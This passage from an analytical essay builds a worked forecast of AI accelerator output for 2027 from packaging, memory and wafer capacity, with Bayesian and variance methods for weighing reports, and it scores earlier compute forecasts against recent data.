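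A Morgan Stanley note from September 2026 contains a likely case of this overlap. According to a summary of the note on the Chinese financial website 金融界, *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”，预计2028年AI半导体资本开支继续“超车”，2.5D封装产能再增50%* (2026), an unnamed AI lab has booked 15,000 to 30,000 CoWoS wafers for 2027 through Broadcom. These are presumably part of the 484,000 that the bank expects Broadcom to need that year. If the lab is OpenAI, the same chips also count toward the 10 gigawatts it announced with Broadcom in 2025.

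Estimates of past production need similar corrections. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's 700,000 unsold H200s separately, so it subtracts their cost, about $2.45 billion, from the company's $8.8 billion of finished goods before estimating how many Blackwell chips the rest represents. It also leaves out AMD's unfinished goods at the end of 2025, because most of those chips appear in the next quarter's sales.

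The third step uses a simple formula. If V is the volume in a report, c is the fraction that will become chips, and s(t) is the share of those chips that will arrive in period t, then

expected deliveries in period t = sum over all reports of V × c × s(t).

Suppose a lab signs a letter of intent for 1,000,000 accelerators between 2027 and 2029. A forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of a contract, that a contract would cover 70% of the volume, and that 80% of the contracted chips would arrive by the end of 2029. The expected total is 336,000 (1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). If a tenth of them arrive in 2027, the letter adds about 34,000 accelerators to the forecast for that year. Counting the full 1,000,000 and dividing it evenly over the three years would add about 333,000.

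Each fraction has to assume that the previous step has happened. If the 80% already allowed for the chance that no contract is signed, the calculation would count that risk twice. The 336,000 is an average of two very different outcomes, and there is a 40% chance that the lab gets nothing under this deal.

During a shortage, the conversion rate mainly affects who gets the chips. If a lab withdraws from an order and Nvidia sells the chips to another buyer, the lab's total falls but world output stays the same. A forecaster of world output should therefore start from capacity, and apply conversion rates only where cancelled orders would leave factories idle.

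### Reports with one origin

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change a forecast. In terms of odds,

odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false).

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that TSMC will have capacity for 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2027. A newspaper then reports that it will, and the forecaster considers such a report twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which is a probability of 67%. Ten independent reports of the same quality would raise the odds from 1:1 to 1,024:1, or 99.9%.

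If nine of the ten articles simply copied the first, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 67%. Copies can add a little evidence if editors check a story before repeating it. If each copy were 2% more likely to appear when the claim was true than when it was false, all nine together would raise the probability to about 70%.

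Even analysts who don't copy each other often rely on the same suppliers, so their errors are correlated. An average of n equally good estimates, whose errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, is as accurate as an average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.8, ten estimates are worth about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for CoWoS estimates, but it is probably high.

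### The scarcest component

If all accelerators were the same, the maximum output would be the smallest of these ratios:

logic wafers ÷ logic wafers per chip, packaging wafers ÷ packaging wafers per chip, HBM ÷ HBM per chip.

The amount of each component needed per chip includes losses from failed dies and packages. If a forecast covers several kinds of chip, their combined use of each component can't exceed its supply. A forecast of more deliveries than the component supply allows must be lowered, however firm the contracts are.

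Using the central estimate for each component in the formula can overstate average output, because the scarcest component limits production. Suppose packaging and memory could each support either 8 million or 12 million accelerators, with equal and independent chances. Each supports 10 million on average, but output reaches 12 million only when both can support that many, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 8 million, so average output is 9 million.

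A simulation draws a value for each uncertain input, applies the limits, records the output, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 90% of the outputs gives the forecast's range. Inputs that depend on the same event, such as a recession that makes many customers cancel, should change together in each draw.

Epoch AI uses simulations for its component estimates, partly to check its inputs. In about 5% of its simulations for 2025, the four large designers used more HBM than memory makers produced, while their CoWoS use almost never exceeded supply over the full year. A much higher percentage would mean some of Epoch AI's assumptions about supply or use were wrong.

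### A forecast for 2027

Recent reports put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 200,000 a month at the end of 2027. If capacity rises evenly, it will average 165,000 wafers a month in 2027, or 1.98 million for the year. In July, Morgan Stanley estimated worldwide demand for 2027 at 2.68 million wafers, about 700,000 more than TSMC could supply.

Other packaging companies plan enough capacity to fill it. Morgan Stanley expects capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging to average 250,000 wafers a month across all companies in 2027, according to 金融界. Subtracting 165,000 for TSMC and 15,000 to 20,000 for Intel's rival process, EMIB-T, leaves about 67,500 a month, or 810,000 for the year. Most of this remaining capacity is presumably at ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor.

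The other packaging companies probably won't process that many wafers, because their new lines are starting up more slowly than Morgan Stanley expected. The bank has cut its 2027 forecast for AMD's Venice server processor, which depends partly on these companies, from 5.6 million units to 4.4 million. In June the forecast was 6.75 million, according to *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技. Morgan Stanley earlier expected TSMC's chip-stacking lines to produce only two-thirds of their capacity in 2027. If the other companies also produced two-thirds of their capacity, they would process 540,000 wafers, about 160,000 fewer than needed to fill the gap.

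The September note lowers demand to 2.51 million wafers, and 540,000 would be just enough to cover the smaller gap. But part of the reduction seems to come from the slow start at the packaging companies, since AMD can't use wafers that nobody can package. The bank's demand figure therefore already reflects some limits on supply.

If TSMC runs at 95% of capacity, it will process 1.88 million wafers, for a worldwide total of 2.42 million. Converting this into accelerators depends on their size. The Morgan Stanley note from May assumes 14 B300s per wafer, but its figures imply only about eight of the larger Rubin. The September figures imply eight to ten of AMD's next accelerators, and 20 to 30 of Microsoft's Maia 200. An average of 10 is plausible for 2027, when Rubin should be Nvidia's main product, but it is a judgment. If 80% of the wafers carry accelerators rather than server processors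 or networking chips, and 98% of the packages work, output is

2.42 million × 0.80 × 10 × 0.98 = 19.0 million accelerators.

Multiplying the July demand figure by 14 would give 37.5 million accelerators, almost twice as many. Treating demand as output inflates the count by 11%, forgetting the processors inflates it by a further 25%, and assuming that every accelerator is a B300 inflates it by a further 40%. Treating worldwide demand as TSMC's output would overstate that output by about 43%.

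Memory demand provides a check on the conversion. 金融界 puts AI demand for HBM in 2027 at 44.9 billion gigabytes, which must be a mistake for gigabits, because that many gigabytes would be enough for 156 million B300s. 44.9 billion gigabits is 5.6 billion gigabytes, enough for 19.5 million accelerators with 288 gigabytes each. This is close to 19.0 million, but it comes from the same bank and measures demand rather than supply. If memory makers supplied 10% less, output would be limited to about 17.5 million accelerators, even with extra packaging capacity.

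Nvidia's guidance is a more independent check. It implies revenue of about $741 billion in fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027. At $40 billion per gigawatt of Vera Rubin, that is 18.5 gigawatts, or 6.2 million accelerators if each uses 3 kilowatts and 9.3 million if each uses 2. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to need 1.22 million CoWoS wafers in 2027. If 80% of those wafers are for accelerators and each holds eight Rubins, Nvidia would make about 7.7 million, which is within that range.

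Logic wafers may also limit output. If each of the 19 million accelerators used as much silicon as a B200, with the same 60% die yield, making them would take about 1.04 million logic wafers. TSMC shipped about 1.28 million 3-nanometre wafers to all its customers in 2025. Some accelerators will use older processes, and TSMC is expanding, but the margin is much smaller than it was. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that all three were in short supply in September.

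Morgan Stanley has cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium3 production in 2027 from 2.38 million chips to 2 million, according to *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips* (Faisal, 2026). The bank blames shortages of components and data center infrastructure, and competition for 3-nanometre capacity.

The table gives plausible ranges for the packaging calculation.

| Input for 2027 | Low | Central | High | Basis |
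|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's average capacity, wafers a month | 147,500 | 165,000 | 190,000 | Published forecasts for the end of 2027 |
| Share of TSMC's capacity in use | 88% | 95% | 99% | Judgment |
| Wafers processed by other companies | 400,000 | 540,000 | 750,000 | Judgment, based on planned capacity |
| Share of wafers that carry accelerators | 70% | 80% | 90% | Judgment |
| Accelerators per wafer | 8 | 10 | 13 | Published figures for each product, but judgment for the mix |
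| Packages that work | 96% | 98% | 99% | Reported yield for 2026 |

Multiplying all the low values gives 10.5 million accelerators, and multiplying all the high values gives 35 million, but the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If they vary independently and each has a 90% chance of being within its range, the 90% range for output is roughly 14 million to 26 million. Reaching the top of that range would require much more memory and logic than the central estimate.

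Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from the number of accelerators per wafer. TSMC's capacity at the end of 2027, which gets most of the press coverage, contributes about a tenth. A forecaster would therefore learn more from a good estimate of the product mix than from another capacity report. The mix matters less for total computing power, because larger packages are generally more powerful.

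The 19 million also refers to accelerators packaged in 2027, but accelerators are packaged about eight weeks before they are sold. Starting and ending the period eight weeks earlier, to match 2027 sales, lowers TSMC's capacity from 1.98 million wafers to about 1.85 million.

### Weights for different horizons

When several kinds of evidence give different estimates, statisticians often average them, weighting each in proportion to 1 ÷ (typical error)². If company guidance is typically wrong by 6% and a capacity-based estimate by 25%, guidance should get about 95% of the weight. This works only if the errors are independent and somebody has measured them, which is rare for AI chips.

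The weights in the table are for forecasting world output. Each weight applies to the estimate that one kind of evidence would give on its own, after duplicates are removed.

| Evidence | One quarter ahead | One year | Three years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments, revenue and inventory | 55% | 20% | 5% | Production times support the first weight; judgment for the others |
| Company guidance | 25% | 15% | 5% | A short record for quarters; judgment beyond that |
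| Purchase commitments and reservations | 10% | 20% | 15% | Judgment |
| Estimates of packaging, memory and wafer capacity | 10% | 30% | 20% | A partial record for CoWoS; otherwise judgment |
| Investment, factories under construction and equipment orders | 0% | 10% | 35% | Building times support the direction; the sizes are judgment |
| Letters of intent, announced deals and customers' forecasts | 0% | 5% | 20% | Judgment |

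The weights can't be derived directly from data, and even the two records, for Nvidia's guidance and CoWoS forecasts, are thin. Nvidia beat its guidance by 5 to 7% in the two quarters discussed earlier, so a forecaster might add about 6% to its next guidance figure, but two quarters could easily be unrepresentative. Early forecasts of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 ranged from 88,000 to 150,000 wafers a month, and the latest estimates are about 130,000.

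Present output gets little weight in a three-year forecast because small differences in growth compound. If output grows by 30 to 100% a year, it will be 7 to 19% higher after a quarter, but 2.2 to 8 times as high after three years. Chips sold at the end of 2029 will come partly from factories that companies haven't started building, and whether they build them depends on what they expect and can finance.

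Customers' plans therefore deserve more weight in a forecast this far ahead, even though they are no more likely to become orders. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including their lithography machines. An offer to finance a factory is better evidence about 2029 than a letter that only states a volume, though SK Hynix still has to accept the offer and build the factory.

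Investment plans can also point to a slowdown before it appears in sales. Morgan Stanley expects data center spending by the four largest cloud companies to grow by about 60% in 2027 but only 12% in 2028. It still expects average capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging to grow by about 50% in 2028, because chips are getting larger and more kinds of chip need it.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model by Epoch AI, treats long-run computing power mainly as a result of investment. Better AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips and research, while adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive. The basic version assumes that a single planner with perfect foresight makes all investment decisions, so it can't reproduce a glut like the one in 2001. *GATE* is more useful for studying how investment and automation affect each other than for predicting chip production in a particular year.

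A forecast for a single customer should give contracts more weight than the table does, and estimates of total capacity less, because world output could match a forecast exactly while Google got half the chips the forecaster expected.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

In the 2023 essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the chance that AI will be able to do almost all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiply the probabilities of ten events, each conditional on the earlier ones, and get 0.4%. They give a 46% chance to one of these events, a massive expansion in chip and power production.

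"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives its lowest probability, 16%, to the cost of running human-level AI falling below $25 an hour. It forecast that hardware would become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years, which is about 36% a year. Chip supply isn't the main reason for the paper's low overall estimate, which would rise only to about 0.9% if the expansion of chip production were certain.

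Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that making 100,000 wafers for AI would be easy but that making 1 billion would be nearly impossible. The four largest American designers used about 400,000 logic wafers in 2025 alone. If their use grew by 50% every year, their cumulative total would reach 1 billion in about 2042. Making 1 billion remains difficult, however, because in the final year they would need roughly 100 times as many wafers as the whole industry's advanced factories made in 2025. The paper's doubt that companies would invest enormous sums while returns were uncertain looks weaker, because cloud companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers. The overall forecast can't be scored until 2043.

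Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether power, chips, data and communication delays would stop training runs from growing. It projected that chip production could grow by 30 to 100% a year, with packaging and HBM as the main limits. TSMC's CoWoS capacity has since grown by about 86% a year, from roughly 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 130,000 at the end of 2026. So far, growth has been near the top of the projected range.

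TSMC's own plans at the time were too low. Growth of 60% a year would have raised capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 59,000 by the end of 2026, less than half the current estimate. In its study, Epoch also expected the supply of advanced logic wafers to be a smaller problem than packaging, because AI used so few of them. That was right for 2024 and 2025, but the shortages of 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre capacity in September 2026 suggest it no longer is.

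The third forecast, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), supported AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean estimated that the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 and that this would grow about 2.25 times a year, to 100 million by December 2027. He expected chip production to grow by 65% a year and efficiency by 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had assumed almost the same improvement in efficiency as an upper limit, so the two works reach very different conclusions mostly because of other assumptions.

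| Date | Dean's growth path, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's sales data |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |
| End of 2026 | 41 million | About 47 million, if sales grow as fast as in 2025 |

Dean's total was slightly low for the first date and may be low for the second, though the 47 million figure is an extrapolation. He probably underestimated production growth in 2026. TSMC's average CoWoS capacity appears to have risen by about 86% that year, from 54,000 wafers a month to 100,000, although the number of accelerators grew more slowly because packages got larger. A total can be nearly right when errors in production and efficiency partly cancel out.

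Two of these forecasts underestimated how quickly companies would invest or expand supply, as did TSMC and many analysts. That is a reason not to treat a company's current building plan as a maximum. But all this evidence comes from a boom, and forecasters who had corrected their estimates upwards in 2000 would have overestimated demand in 2001.

### From shipped chips to running chips

A forecast of shipments overestimates the computing power in use. After a sale, server makers have to combine accelerators with processors, networking equipment and cooling, and the operator has to install and test the machines in a building with enough electricity.

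When shipments are growing quickly, even a short delay has a large effect. If all chips start running d months after shipment, and cumulative shipments double every T months, then

running chips = shipped chips × 2^(−d/T).

If cumulative shipments grow from 20 million to 47 million H100-equivalents in a year, they double about every 10 months. At that rate, if chips started running three months after they shipped, 81% of the computing power shipped so far would be running. The share would be 66% with a six-month delay and 44% with a one-year delay. Nobody publishes the average delay, and it probably varies widely between companies.

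A shortage of power could lengthen the delay. At 2 kilowatts each, 19 million accelerators would need 38 gigawatts, about nine times the capacity of the OpenAI campus in Ohio. The first phase of that campus should be ready only around 2028. The requirement may be lower, because some custom chips use less power than Nvidia's. According to Morgan Stanley's American analysts, cloud companies have also built many data centers ahead of the demand they expect between 2027 and 2029. If those buildings have electricity, operators could install some of the new chips within weeks.

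Faisal's account of Trainium3 suggests that unfinished data centers can also reduce chip production, because Amazon might order fewer chips if it had nowhere to install more. A forecaster who counted that limit in both the shipment forecast and the installation delay would underestimate the total.

Operators also retire old chips, keep some as spares and switch others off for repairs. If 5% of the chips shipped so far have been retired and 5% of the rest are out of service at any time, a three-month delay leaves about 73% of the total available to run AI models.
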